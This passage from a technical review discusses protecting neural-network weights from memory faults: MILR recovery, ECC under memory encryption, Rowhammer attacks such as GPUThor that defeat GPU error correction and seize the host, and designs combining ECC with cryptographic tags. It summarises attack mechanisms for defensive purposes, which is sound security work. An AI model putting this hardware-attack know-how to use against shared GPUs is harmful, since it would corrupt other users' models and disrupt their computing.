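Convolutional layers are harder to repair. Each filter slides across the image and has F × F × Z weights, where F is its width and Z is the number of input channels. A filter that stops at G × G positions yields G² equations. In the last convolutional layer of one test network, each filter has 288 unknown weights but only 100 equations, too few to solve for them all. Rather than store many extra outputs to supply the missing equations, MILR keeps checksums over groups of four weights in two directions. A wrong weight lies where a failing row group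 crosses a failing column group. MILR treats all other weights as known and solves only for the wrong ones, up to 100 per filter in this layer.

MILR checks for damaged layers at regular intervals. It regenerates a pseudo-random input for each layer and compares one output value per column or filter with a stored value. The check takes 10 to 18 milliseconds, about as long as classifying a single image, or 200 to 300 images when the system processes them in large batches. Faults that occur between checks affect the network's answers until the next check.

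### What the tests showed

Ponader and colleagues tested three small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits from MNIST and two for small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They report accuracy as a percentage of the undamaged network's accuracy, so 100% means a full recovery.

In one set of tests, the researchers modeled unencrypted memory by flipping each bit independently with a fixed probability. At a bit error rate of 5 in 10,000, the smaller CIFAR-10 network kept 16.9% of its accuracy with SECDED, 80.2% with MILR and 100% with both. At that rate, about 11,000 of its 698,000 weights contain at least one wrong bit. SECDED repairs the weights with a single flipped bit, which leaves roughly a hundred damaged. Those are still enough to ruin the network, but because there are so few, it is much less likely that two layers between the same checkpoints need large repairs. Below one flip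 in 100,000 bits, SECDED alone was enough for this network.

The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of ECC. The simulated SECDED code did nothing when a word contained two flips, so the network used the wrong value. A real controller normally reports an uncorrectable error, as the one in the Amazon patent does, and the system can then reload the weights.

The researchers inverted every bit of randomly chosen weights to imitate errors in plaintext space. SECDED cannot repair any of these errors. MILR restored the MNIST network to 99.9% of its accuracy at error rates up to 5 in 10,000 weights. The smaller CIFAR-10 network began to lose accuracy above 1 in 10,000, because errors more often damaged several layers between the same checkpoints.

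These rates are high, but encryption makes them less far-fetched. For another calculation, Ponader and colleagues assume a worst case of 75,000 errors per billion hours in each megabit of memory. At that rate, a given bit has about a 7 in 10 million chance of flipping within a year, and without correction the bit error rate would take more than 700 years to reach 5 in 10,000. In encrypted memory, each flip garbles a whole block, so a weight is damaged if any of the 128 bits in its block flips. Five in 10,000 weights would be garbled after about six years.

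However, none of the tests decrypted a damaged block, and inverted weights differ from garbled ones. Inverting all 32 bits of the weight 0.05 gives about −90. A real decryption error gives the weight a random exponent. About half the time, the result is 2 or more and can reach 10³⁸, and otherwise it is usually so close to zero that the weight effectively disappears. This difference should not matter as long as only one layer between two checkpoints is damaged, because MILR does not use the wrong values when it solves for the right ones. If the calculation passes through a second damaged layer, a value near 10³⁸ would probably ruin the repair, whereas −90 would only make it less accurate. Garbled weights do come in groups of four neighbours, though, which affect fewer layers than the same number scattered at random.

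The third set of tests replaced all the weights of one layer with random numbers. MILR completely restored every dense layer but only two of the 16 convolutional layers in the three networks, because the others had too few equations.

### Whether a plain copy would do better

The weights could also be repaired by keeping a second copy. The storage figures make this hard to dismiss:

| Network | Plain copy of the weights | SECDED check bits | MILR data | Convolutional layers that MILR can rebuild completely |
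|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.68 MB | 1.46 MB | 6.81 MB | 1 of 3 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 2.79 MB | 0.61 MB | 1.51 MB | 1 of 7 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 9.56 MB | 2.09 MB | 8.50 MB | 0 of 6 |

On MNIST, MILR needs more space than the copy because of the condition M ≥ N. One dense layer, with 6,400 inputs and 256 outputs, contains 98% of this network's weights. To solve for them, MILR needs 6,400 rows of input, and the outputs for these rows contain 6,400 × 256 numbers, as many as the layer has weights. Choosing different equations would not help, since determining 1.6 million independent unknowns takes at least 1.6 million numbers. MILR saves space on the CIFAR-10 networks mainly because it gives up the ability to rebuild most of their convolutional layers.

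Ponader and colleagues answer that the checkpoints do not have to occupy working memory. They can sit on a disk or solid-state drive, which is cheaper and which redundancy can make very reliable. But the same is true of a copy of the weights, which most systems already have because they loaded the weights from a file. Ponader and colleagues also point out that a copy alone cannot detect errors. The system could detect them by also storing a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of a few dozen bytes that changes whenever the data does. With one hash per layer, it could identify which layers had changed and reload them exactly. It could repair any number of layers at once, with no rounding errors and no special treatment for convolutions.

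A hash also detects changes more reliably than MILR's check. MILR found all the damaged layers in only 78.6% of the MNIST tests and 64.7% of those on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. This did little harm, because the faults it missed barely changed the layer's output, and accuracy on MNIST still returned to 99.9%. Ponader and colleagues present recovery from malicious overwriting as one of MILR's uses, but they tested MILR only with random corruption. Its check amounts to one linear equation per column of weights, so it misses changes that cancel each other out in that equation. Random faults almost never cancel, but an attacker who knew the stored seed could choose changes that do. Nobody knows a practical way to change data without changing a good modern hash.

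That leaves MILR useful mainly for a device that runs a mostly convolutional network, has too little reliable storage for a full copy of the weights, and suffers faults that damage a limited number of them. Ponader and colleagues expect the method to extend beyond convolutional networks, the only kind they tested. In a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, nearly all the weights are in dense matrix multiplications, so the same equations and storage requirement apply. Layers could share checkpoints to save space, but then fewer layers could be repaired at once. Each repair would also involve thousands of unknowns, and Ponader and colleagues warn that rounding errors get worse in large systems of equations.

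### What current processors do

Computing ECC check bits on plaintext, before encryption, would make ECC nearly worthless in servers, so it seems very unlikely that any major vendor does this. However, public documents rarely state the order. Rambus' *IME-IP-340 Inline Memory Encryption Engine*, which chip designers can license, sits between the processor and the memory controller, so any ECC that the controller adds covers ciphertext. Intel (2026) places its AES-XTS engine directly in the path to external memory but does not say where ECC is applied.

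The vendors differ more on what happens to errors that ECC misses. AES-XTS cannot detect them, since every ciphertext decrypts to some plaintext. NIST approves the mode only for keeping stored data confidential and notes that it does not authenticate the data. Some Intel processors offer an additional integrity mode, which computes a MAC of 28 or 29 bits (the document gives both figures) over the ciphertext of each 64-byte line. If the tag does not match when the processor reads the line, the memory system returns a fixed pattern in place of the data and marks it as "poisoned", so that software cannot mistake it for valid weights. A randomly corrupted line would pass a 28-bit check about once in 270 million cases. Because the error is reported, the system can reload the weights. However, the tag takes up memory reserved for ECC, and Intel acknowledges that this reduces reliability.

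AMD protects integrity differently. In SEV-SNP, the current form of its technology, the processor keeps a table of who owns each page of memory and lets only the owner write to that page (AMD, 2020). This stops a malicious hypervisor from overwriting a customer's weights. The check misses a bit that flips inside a memory chip, because no program has written anything and the table does not record the page's contents. ECC has to catch such an error, and if it fails, the virtual machine may receive a garbled block without warning. AMD's threat model also excludes attackers who tamper with the memory connection while the machine is running. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) repeated this position after researchers had read encrypted data by placing a device on that connection.

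Large networks mostly run on GPUs, and whether a GPU's memory is encrypted depends on the GPU model. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that NVIDIA's protected mode requires a CPU with TDX or SEV. In the basic arrangement, the virtual machine sends encrypted weights to the GPU through a shared buffer, and the GPU decrypts them into its own protected memory. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list encryption between the GPU and its external memory chips for one product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, and mention none for the Hopper and B200 data-centre GPUs. If a GPU stores weights unencrypted, a single flipped bit does not corrupt other bits, so ordinary ECC can correct it.

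## Error-correcting memory as a defence against Rowhammer on GPUs

Ordinary ECC corrects single-bit errors caused by radiation and ageing in GPU memory. In July 2025 NVIDIA began recommending it as a defence against attackers too, after researchers at the University of Toronto used Rowhammer to flip bits in an NVIDIA GPU. In August 2026 the Toronto group published a stronger attack that crashed a GPU despite ECC and gave an ordinary user control of the host computer.

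### GPUHammer and NVIDIA's advice

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Its GDDR6 memory is divided into hundreds of sections called banks. The researchers tested four banks and found eight bits that they could flip.

They tried four of these flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and either was enough to ruin any of the classifiers. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one flip and to 0.02% with the other. The remaining two hit mantissa bits and had almost no effect. Each figure is the worst of 50 attempts on different weights, but with one of the harmful flips, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy over 99% of a classifier's accuracy. Hong and colleagues had predicted this kind of damage from simulations in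 2019. The attack did not work on 32-bit weights, because none of the flips lined up with a top exponent bit.

The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, and ECC had to be off. ECC is off by default on this card because its check bits are stored in ordinary memory, where they take up 6.5% of the space and reduce bandwidth by up to 12%. In tests by Lin and colleagues, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%.

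NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn on system-level ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). AMD, in its security notice *GPUHammer*, pointed to the same feature on AMD's GDDR6 cards. This was good advice at the time, since all eight flips were in different rows and ECC can correct a single flip in a word. On the project's website, Lin and colleagues also recommended ECC, but they warned that later attacks might flip several bits at once and get past the error correction in newer GPUs. Attackers had already defeated ECC in ordinary server memory in 2019.

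### How SECDED repairs one flip and misreads three

The (8,4) extended Hamming code is a small SECDED code, with four data bits and four check bits in each word.

Suppose that the data is 1011. These four bits go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of the word. Three check bits go into positions 1, 2 and 4, and each makes the number of 1s in its group even:

- Group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
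- Group 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The eighth bit makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. The stored word is 01100110.

Each of the first seven positions belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to it. Position 5, for instance, is in groups 1 and 4. If the bit at position 5 flips, exactly those two groups end up with an odd number of 1s, and adding their numbers gives the position of the error.

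| Flipped positions | Word as read | Groups that fail | Number of 1s | Outcome | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | 4 | No error | 1011 |
| 5 | 01101110 | 1 and 4 (sum 5) | 5 | Position 5 repaired | 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | 01101010 | 1 and 2 (sum 3) | 4 | Uncorrectable error reported | None |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 01101000 | 4 (sum 4) | 3 | Position 4 "repaired" | 1100 |

After two flips, the failed groups add up to 3, the position of a correct bit. But the number of 1s is even, which a single flip could not produce, so the hardware does not attempt a repair. After three flips, the number of 1s is odd, as it is after one flip. The hardware therefore changes the bit at position 4, all the checks pass, and the program receives 1100 with a report of a successful correction.

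Any two valid words in this code differ in at least four positions, so a word with one flipped bit is still closer to the original than to any other valid word. Two flips can leave it equally far from several valid words. Three flips leave it one bit away from a different valid word, and the hardware "corrects" it to that word. In this small code, all 56 possible triple flips are miscorrected this way.

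NVIDIA has not published the error-correcting code its GPUs use. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from its behaviour in *GPUThor* that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data. The actual code must differ somewhat from this description, because a SECDED code with eight check bits can cover at most 120 data bits and 16 bytes contain 128. But their experiments confirmed that the GPU code handles one, two and three bit flips much as the small code does.

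### Why a higher flip rate defeats the code

In the spring of 2026, researchers published three more attacks on the A6000, called GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes how the attacks used bit flips in GPU memory to take over the whole computer. ECC stopped all three because they produced so few flips that two were unlikely to occur in the same word.

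A short calculation shows how quickly that protection disappears. Suppose that F flips land at random in a bank of W words. They form about F²/2 pairs, and any given pair lands in the same word with probability 1/W. The expected number of words with two flips is therefore

F² / (2W)

and a similar argument gives F³ / (6W²) for words with three. On the A6000, a bank contains about 8.4 million 16-byte words. The table combines this formula with the flip counts that Lin and colleagues collected for each attack.

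| Attack | Flips per bank on the A6000 | Expected double flips per bank |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2 | 0.0000002 |
| GeForge | 2.2 | 0.0000003 |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | 0.000002 |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | 0.0005 |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | 12 |

GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many flips as GPUHammer, so the expected number of double flips rose by the square of that ratio, a factor of roughly 50 million.

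The measurements agree well with the formula. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues attacked four banks on each of four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. They counted 387 words with two flips and two words with three. Using each card's average flip rate, the formula predicts about 335 words with two flips and 0.5 with three. The A5000, by far the most vulnerable card, accounted for 306 of the words with two flips and both words with three.

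The flips thus seem to have landed in the same words mostly by chance. The attackers only needed to cause enough flips overall, without aiming two at one word. The bit-flip attacks on networks, by contrast, depend on finding the right bits.

SECDED is a good choice against natural faults because double flips are rare when single flips are rare, as they were in the GPU cluster that Cui and colleagues followed. But designers estimate the flip rate from experience with natural faults, and an attacker can raise the actual rate.

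### The attack with ECC on

Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. For those cards, the evidence that ECC would fail comes from the bit flips counted with ECC off.

On the A6000, they again attacked four banks, for about a day per bank with each data pattern. ECC detected 94 uncorrectable errors, about one per hour. It also miscorrected one triple flip, changing a fourth bit and recording the error as corrected. Some news coverage gives different figures. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the 387 double flips occurred with ECC on, and both it and CyberInsider (2026) report one reset every two hours.

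Even one silent miscorrection in several days of continuous attack could be enough to ruin a network. Sixteen bytes hold eight 16-bit weights, so eight of the 128 bits are top exponent bits. If the four wrong bits fall at random among the 128, the chance that at least one hits a top exponent bit is about 23%. Lin and colleagues did not test this on a network.

### How correct detection becomes denial of service

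Error-correcting memory correctly detected the 94 uncorrectable errors, but on these cards each such error terminates every program on the GPU, including those of other users, and makes the GPU unusable until it is reset. This policy is reasonable for natural faults, since they rarely cause double flips and a crash is usually better than a wrong result. However, an attacker who can cause an uncorrectable error every hour can use the policy to keep the GPU out of service.

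Lin and colleagues estimate that 23.5 errors per day would make the GPU unavailable 22.7% of the time, based on an average recovery time of 0.3 hours from a study of cloud GPUs. A training run would also lose all progress since its last saved state. They expect the A5000 to have one uncorrectable error every 20 minutes, which would keep it offline for nearly half the day at the same recovery time.

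The repair policy causes a further problem. After each uncorrectable error, the GPU permanently replaces the affected memory row with a spare, which makes sense if the row is wearing out. But each bank has only eight spares, and the ninth error sets a flag that marks the card as defective and eligible for replacement. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a free replacement under warranty.

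Ignoring double flips would keep the GPU running, but programs would then compute with corrupted data. NVIDIA's server GPUs from the A100 onwards have a better compromise, called error containment, which stops only the affected program. This protects other users from most of the crashes, but it does not help if the attacker wanted to stop the program that crashes.

### Taking control of the host computer

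With ECC on, Lin and colleagues also gained administrator rights on the host computer from an ordinary user's program by corrupting the tables that determine which memory a program may use. The miscorrected triple flip was enough on its own, because the GPU treated it as a repaired error and let the program continue.

Of the 94 double flips, 26 were also suitable for the attack, even though ECC had correctly identified the error in each case. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop programs after an uncorrectable error, and until then they can still read the corrupted word. The hardware seems to attempt a repair even after detecting an uncorrectable error, so the corrupted words contained about five wrong bits on average.

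The attack using double flips succeeded only when the host's IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory the GPU can reach, and it is often off by default. The attack using the triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on.

An attacker who takes over a GPU and can write to all of its memory is a greater threat to a neural network than one who can only flip a few weights, because they can replace any weight with any value. ECC offers no protection against this, since the memory controller treats the changes as normal writes.

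### What ECC still achieves

ECC still stops the earlier attacks and makes GPUThor far slower. A complete takeover took about a minute on each of the four cards with ECC off, but with ECC on, the attack on the A6000 took four days of preparation and a final step of less than two minutes. An attacker who rents a GPU by the hour would have to pay for those days, and the preparation depends on the attacker's data staying in predictable places in memory. Lin and colleagues assumed for this attack that nobody else was using the GPU.

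Four days is also long enough for an administrator to notice the attack. Every flip that ECC repairs increases a counter, so a sudden rise in corrected errors is a warning sign. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that a miscorrected triple flip does not trigger the row replacement that an administrator might also watch for. Ordinary users can read the counter too, so an attacker can use it to learn when a flip has occurred.

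NVIDIA updated its guidance on 21 August 2026, four days before the paper appeared. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing resources for researchers, the guidance advises administrators to use several layers of protection: keep ECC on, turn on the IOMMU and check that it works, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. The summary states that ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself" and that NVIDIA expects a properly configured IOMMU to block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. That expectation fits the results for double flips better than those for the triple flip.

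Separating users can keep one customer's weights out of the memory banks that another customer can disturb, though it does not prevent bit flips. Lin and colleagues noted in 2025 that two NVIDIA features already separate users this way. One divides a GPU's memory between customers along hardware boundaries, and the other, confidential computing, assigns whole GPUs to a single virtual machine. Neither helps if the attacker's code is running inside the customer's own virtual machine, for example in a downloaded package.

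### Data-centre GPUs

Most large networks run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of Rowhammer flipping bits on such a GPU. GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA's notice also mentions no flips on the HBM2e devices tested.

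These results show only that particular attacks failed on particular cards, not that HBM is safe. The A10 has GDDR6 memory and is from the same generation as the four vulnerable cards, yet GPUThor found no flips on it either. Lin and colleagues suggest that the unaffected cards may have different built-in defences against Rowhammer, which a more sophisticated attack might overcome.

HBM chips are vulnerable to Rowhammer in principle. Olgun and Osseiran (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, flipped bits in six HBM2 chips and found large differences between them. They used programmable test boards, which give researchers much more control over the memory than a GPU program has. In one chip, they also found an undocumented defence that tracks how often rows are accessed.

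Newer data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, have an additional error-correcting code inside the memory chips. It repairs single flips before they reach the rest of the system, which makes attacks harder but also hides early signs of vulnerability from researchers and administrators. This code can also miscorrect a word that has too many flips. Lin and colleagues argue that the takeover through triple flips would still work on the A100 and later GPUs because these use codes of SECDED strength. An attacker would first have to produce triple flips on one of these GPUs.

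### Stronger codes and better memory

A code that corrects more flips would help at current flip rates. By the same reasoning as before, words with four flips should be about 700 times rarer on the A5000 than words with three. Lin and colleagues mention Chipkill, a server code designed to survive the failure of an entire memory chip, but its extra check bits could take up considerable storage and bandwidth. Chipkill can also correct only a limited number of flips per word, and a more intense attack could exceed that limit.

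A MAC would almost certainly detect any number of flips but could not repair them, so an attacker could still cause crashes. Preventing those crashes requires memory that prevents the flips themselves. One method, per-row activation counting, counts how often each row is accessed and refreshes its neighbours before they lose their contents. It is part of the DDR5 standard for ordinary computer memory, but GPU makers would have to build it into new cards, since a software update cannot add it to existing ones.

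## Storing an error-correcting code and a cryptographic tag together

An error-correcting code can repair data incorrectly. *ECC.fail* found that two bit flips are often enough to cause this on two generations of Intel server processors. It is much harder to get corrupted data past a MAC, but a MAC cannot repair anything.

When memory stores an error-correcting code (ECC) and a message authentication code (MAC) together, the memory controller can try a possible repair and use the MAC to check whether it is correct. Several research groups have designed memory that works this way, mostly within the space that ordinary ECC already uses.

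### How often a tag misses an error

If the data changes, the n-bit MAC computed from the new data is effectively random, so it matches the stored MAC with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This holds for any number of bit flips, even if an attacker without the key chose them. Fakhrzadehgan, Patt and colleagues (2022) rejected an ordinary checksum for *SafeGuard* because an attacker could work out its rule and find changes to the data that don't alter the checksum.

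A language model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB, or about 1.09 billion lines of 64 bytes. With one tag per line, the figures are:

| Tag length | Storage for all tags | Chance that one corrupted line passes | Chance that at least one passes if every line is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 bits | 3.8 GB | 1 in 270 million | 98% |
| 32 bits | 4.4 GB | 1 in 4.3 billion | 22% |
| 46 bits | 6.3 GB | 1 in 70 trillion | 1 in 64,000 |
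| 56 bits | 7.7 GB | 1 in 72 quadrillion | 1 in 66 million |
| 64 bits | 8.75 GB | 1 in 18 quintillion | 1 in 17 billion |

Intact lines always pass the tag check, so the size of the model does not affect the risk from a single particle strike. Even a 28-bit tag, the length Intel uses for TDX, is more than long enough for that case. The last column matters when a memory chip fails completely, because each chip supplies part of every line.

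### Dividing up the ECC space

A common server memory module has eight chips for data and a ninth for ECC. For each 64-byte line, the ninth chip stores 64 bits, which SECDED splits into eight codes, one for each 8-byte word. Processors nearly always read whole lines, so a designer can pool the 64 bits and divide them differently.

*SYNERGY* (Saileshwar, Nair and colleagues, 2018) filled the whole pool with a tag. SafeGuard and the later *CSI:Rowhammer* (Juffinger, Lamster and colleagues) split it between a tag and correction data. SafeGuard also has a version for Chipkill modules, which have 16 smaller data chips and two for ECC.

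| Design | Tag | Correction data | What it can repair | Storage beyond ECC memory | Average effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 64 bits | 64 parity bits, stored elsewhere | One whole chip | 12.5% | 20% faster than a secure memory with separate tags |
| SafeGuard | 46 bits | 10-bit code and 8 parity bits | One flip or one faulty pin | None | 0.7% slower than SECDED |
| SafeGuard for Chipkill | 32 bits | 32 parity bits | One whole chip | None | 0.7% slower than Chipkill |
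| CSI:Rowhammer | 56 bits | 8 parity bits | One flip or one faulty contact in hardware, several flips in software | None | 0.7% slower than without the tag check |

Synergy's parity is the XOR of the contents of all nine chips. If one chip fails, XORing the parity with the contents of the other eight recovers the lost data. The controller cannot tell from the parity which chip failed, so it assumes each chip in turn has failed, rebuilds that chip's data and accepts the version that matches the tag. In simulations of seven years of use, Synergy reduced the probability of an uncorrectable error by a factor of 185 compared with SECDED.

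Synergy gains 20% in speed by fetching the tag together with the data rather than in a separate access. Saileshwar and colleagues measured this gain against a system that also encrypted its memory and defended against attackers with physical access. That system ran at less than half the speed of unprotected memory, so Synergy recovers only a small part of the lost speed.

SafeGuard assumes a remote attacker who uses Rowhammer, so it doesn't need most of those mechanisms. Ten bits are enough to locate one flip anywhere in the line. The eight parity bits handle a faulty pin, which can damage one bit in each of the line's eight words. SECDED can repair this damage because each word has its own code. Without the parity bits, SafeGuard's simulated failure rate was 1.25 times that of SECDED, and with them it was almost identical. As *SecDDR* (2022) notes, SafeGuard also avoids the storage and memory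 traffic that Synergy needs for its parity.

To include its tag, SafeGuard gives up the ability to repair single flips in several words of the same line. Natural faults very rarely cause such flips. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues calculate that a 64 GB memory would have such a line about once in 2,500 years, even at 100 times the natural rate of single-bit faults.

An attacker can make two flips in the same line much more common. At GPUThor's flip rate on the A6000, about 12 of a memory bank's 16-byte words and about 49 of its 64-byte lines should contain two flips. SafeGuard would almost certainly detect all 49 but could not repair them, whereas SECDED with 16-byte words could repair most of them. SafeGuard would thus prevent silent corruption but let the same attack cause about four times as many uncorrectable errors as SECDED.

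*Revisiting Residue Codes for Modern Memories* (2021) instead uses a more compact error-correcting code, which gives Chipkill protection with about 30% fewer bits. The freed bits can hold security data or improve Rowhammer detection. On a module with 64 ECC bits per line, this would free roughly 19 bits, and a tag of that size would miss about one corrupted line in half a million.

All the speed measurements come from simulators running general programs, not neural networks. Synergy was tested on SPEC2006 and graph processing, SafeGuard on SPEC2017, and CSI:Rowhammer on PARSEC and SPLASH-2x. Inference would probably slow down less than the worst-affected of these programs, which ran about 4% slower with SafeGuard or CSI:Rowhammer. Both designs delay each read by a few nanoseconds but add no memory traffic, and a processor can request weights early if the order in which it needs them is predictable.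 Synergy's extra traffic comes from updating the parity after each write, and inference does not write to the weights.

The layouts do not transfer directly to a graphics card such as the A6000, which has no ninth chip and reserves only one ECC byte for every 16 bytes of data, or 32 bits per 64-byte line. A 10-bit error-correcting code would leave 22 bits for the tag, so about one corrupted line in four million would pass the tag check. Protecting 128 bytes at a time would allow a 53-bit tag, but the GPU would have to read all 128 bytes to check any of them.

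### Repairing one flip by trial and error

Suppose a 64-byte line holds 64 eight-bit weights, and the 20th weight is 64, or 01000000. A particle strike flips its top bit, which changes the weight to −64. When the processor next reads the line, the controller computes the tag and finds that it doesn't match the stored one.

In CSI:Rowhammer, each of the eight parity bits covers 64 consecutive data bits. Only the third parity bit is wrong, so the flip must be in bytes 17 to 24. The controller inverts the first of these 64 bits and recomputes the tag. The tag still does not match, so the controller restores that bit and tries the next. If it starts with the lowest bit of each byte, it reaches the damaged bit on the 32nd try. The tag now matches, and the processor receives the correct weight.

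This search takes at most 64 tries and about 18 nanoseconds on average. Without the parity bits, it could take 512 tries.

Each wrong candidate has its own small chance of matching the tag by accident. After k wrong candidates, the chance of a false match is about

k / 2ⁿ

which is the same as shortening the tag by log₂ k bits. Sixty-four tries reduce a 56-bit tag to an effective 50 bits, and the chance of a false match is still only about one in 10¹⁵. Synergy needs at most 16 tries for a line of data, so its 64-bit tag keeps an effective strength of 60 bits.

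Longer searches weaken the tag much more. When the hardware cannot repair a line, CSI:Rowhammer passes it to the operating system, which tries combinations of several flips. The tag may be damaged as well, so the software also accepts a near match. If up to three of the tag's 56 bits may differ, 29,317 tags count as correct instead of one, and the strength of a single check falls to about 41 bits. Juffinger and colleagues therefore allow fewer differences as the search gets longer. The chances of a false match in this table follow from their figures for 256-bit blocks:

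| Flipped data bits | Average number of tries | Approximate search time | Tag bits that may differ | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 million | 0.3 seconds | 3 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 6 | 3.1 billion | 11–14 seconds | 2 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 7 | 121 billion | 7–10 minutes | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 | 5.7 trillion | 5–7 hours | 0 | 1 in 13,000 |

A false match is a miscorrection. The odds of one are much higher than the one in 72 quadrillion that a reader might expect from a 56-bit tag. They are still acceptable for an event as rare as eight natural flips in one block, and an attacker could not predict what the false match would contain.

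Weights rarely need such a search, since they do not change during inference and usually exist in a file. CSI:Rowhammer reloads unmodified file data from disk, which repairs any number of bit flips. This works automatically if the program maps the weight file into memory. If the program has copied the weights into ordinary working memory, the operating system has no record of their source file, so the program has to reload them itself.

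A permanently failed chip weakens the tag in another way, because every read then returns damaged data. SafeGuard's 32-bit tag would miss about one such read in four billion, and Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues estimate that a processor would make that many reads in less than a minute. They solve this by recording which chip failed and rebuilding its data from the parity before checking the tag. Unchanging weights are at less risk if the chip returns the same wrong bits each time, since reading a line again repeats the same check. For the 70-billion-weight model, the chance of at least one miss would then stay at about 22% however often the processor read the weights.

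Rebuilding first also slows an attacker. If Rowhammer corrupted one line every 64 milliseconds, a corrupted line would pass the 32-bit tag check after about six months with the ordinary search, or after about nine years if the controller made a single check each time. For the 46-bit tag, the estimate is over 1,000 years. These figures assume that nobody reacts to millions of failed checks in the meantime.

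### When a failed check stops the machine

A system also has to respond to errors it cannot repair. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect small regions of memory, called enclaves, from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. SGX encrypts an enclave's memory and checks it with MACs. If a check fails, the processor locks its memory controller and stops working until someone switches the power off and on. Intel chose this response because it assumed that only an attacker with physical access to the hardware could alter an enclave's memory.

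*SGX-Bomb* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2017) showed that software could also lock the processor. An ordinary program running in its own enclave used Rowhammer to flip a bit in the enclave's memory, and the next read of the damaged data triggered the lock. The attack needed vulnerable memory and permission to run an enclave, but no administrator rights. On a desktop computer with DDR4 memory at its normal settings, the fastest attempt took 283 seconds. Jang and colleagues warn that a cloud customer could shut down a server shared with other customers, and that the provider could not detect the attack in advance because SGX hides the enclave's contents.

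A natural fault would have the same effect. In the field data used for SafeGuard's simulations, each memory chip has about 33 single-bit faults per billion hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 nine-chip modules would have about one every 34 hours. If the SGX policy covered all of this memory and nothing corrected errors first, nearly every such fault would halt a server once a program read the damaged data.

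Correcting errors before raising an alarm prevents most of these outages. SafeGuard reports the remaining errors to the operating system, which can restart the affected program or move it to another machine. An attacker can still cause repeated interruptions, but Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues consider this better than silent corruption, which could let the attacker take over the computer. Saileshwar and colleagues suggest logging corrected errors so that administrators can recognise an unnatural pattern. If a clean copy of the network's weights exists, the least disruptive response is to reload the damaged part into a different area of memory, where the attacker would have to start again.

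### Cheaper tags in neural-network accelerators

An attacker with physical access to memory can save an old line together with its valid tag and put both back later. SafeGuard and CSI:Rowhammer do not defend against this replay attack. The usual defence is to give each line a version number that increases with every write, and to include that number in the tag. The processor has too little internal memory to hold all the version numbers, so it keeps them in external memory, where they need protection too. To protect them, it builds a tree of further tags or counters above them and stores only the root on the chip. Reading one line can then require several extra memory accesses.

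A neural network accelerator can avoid most of this because its memory accesses follow a fixed pattern. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) uses a single constant as the version number for all the weights during inference. This is safe because the weights don't change during inference, so there is no older version for an attacker to restore. Intermediate results do change, but the accelerator writes them in a predictable order, so it can give each write a new version number using two on-chip counters, one for the inputs processed so far and one for the writes during the current input.

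GuardNN also computes one tag per 512 bytes, the amount the test accelerator writes at a time. At 8 bytes each, the tags for the 70-billion-weight model would take up 1.1 GB instead of 8.75 GB. In simulations of an accelerator based on Google's first TPU, conventional protection increased memory traffic during inference by 35.3% on average, and GuardNN by 2.4%. In *MgX*, the same group (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to other accelerators, such as those for video decoding and genome alignment, and measured a slowdown of less than 1% for neural networks.

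Later designs have refined the size of the protected blocks. *SeDA* (2025) bases the size on how the accelerator divides each layer, and adds tags for whole layers and the whole model. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) still describes the overhead of conventional integrity trees as significant, because the hardware has to fetch several levels of the tree from external memory.

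These accelerators use tags to detect tampering, and GuardNN includes no method of repair. Ordinary ECC memory could correct single flips before the accelerator checks the tag. The accelerators' larger blocks reduce tag overhead, but they would make a tag-guided search slower than in SafeGuard or CSI:Rowhammer. Without parity bits, a 512-byte block has 4,096 candidates for a single flip and about 8.4 million for a double flip, compared with 512 and about 131,000 in a 64-byte line.

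Reloading the weights would avoid the search. On GuardNN's hardware prototype, which encrypts memory but does not check tags, importing VGG's 138 million weights took 43 milliseconds. At that rate, importing 70 billion weights would take about 22 seconds, so a large model would need a way to reload only the block whose tag check failed.

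## Checksums and codes over the weights themselves

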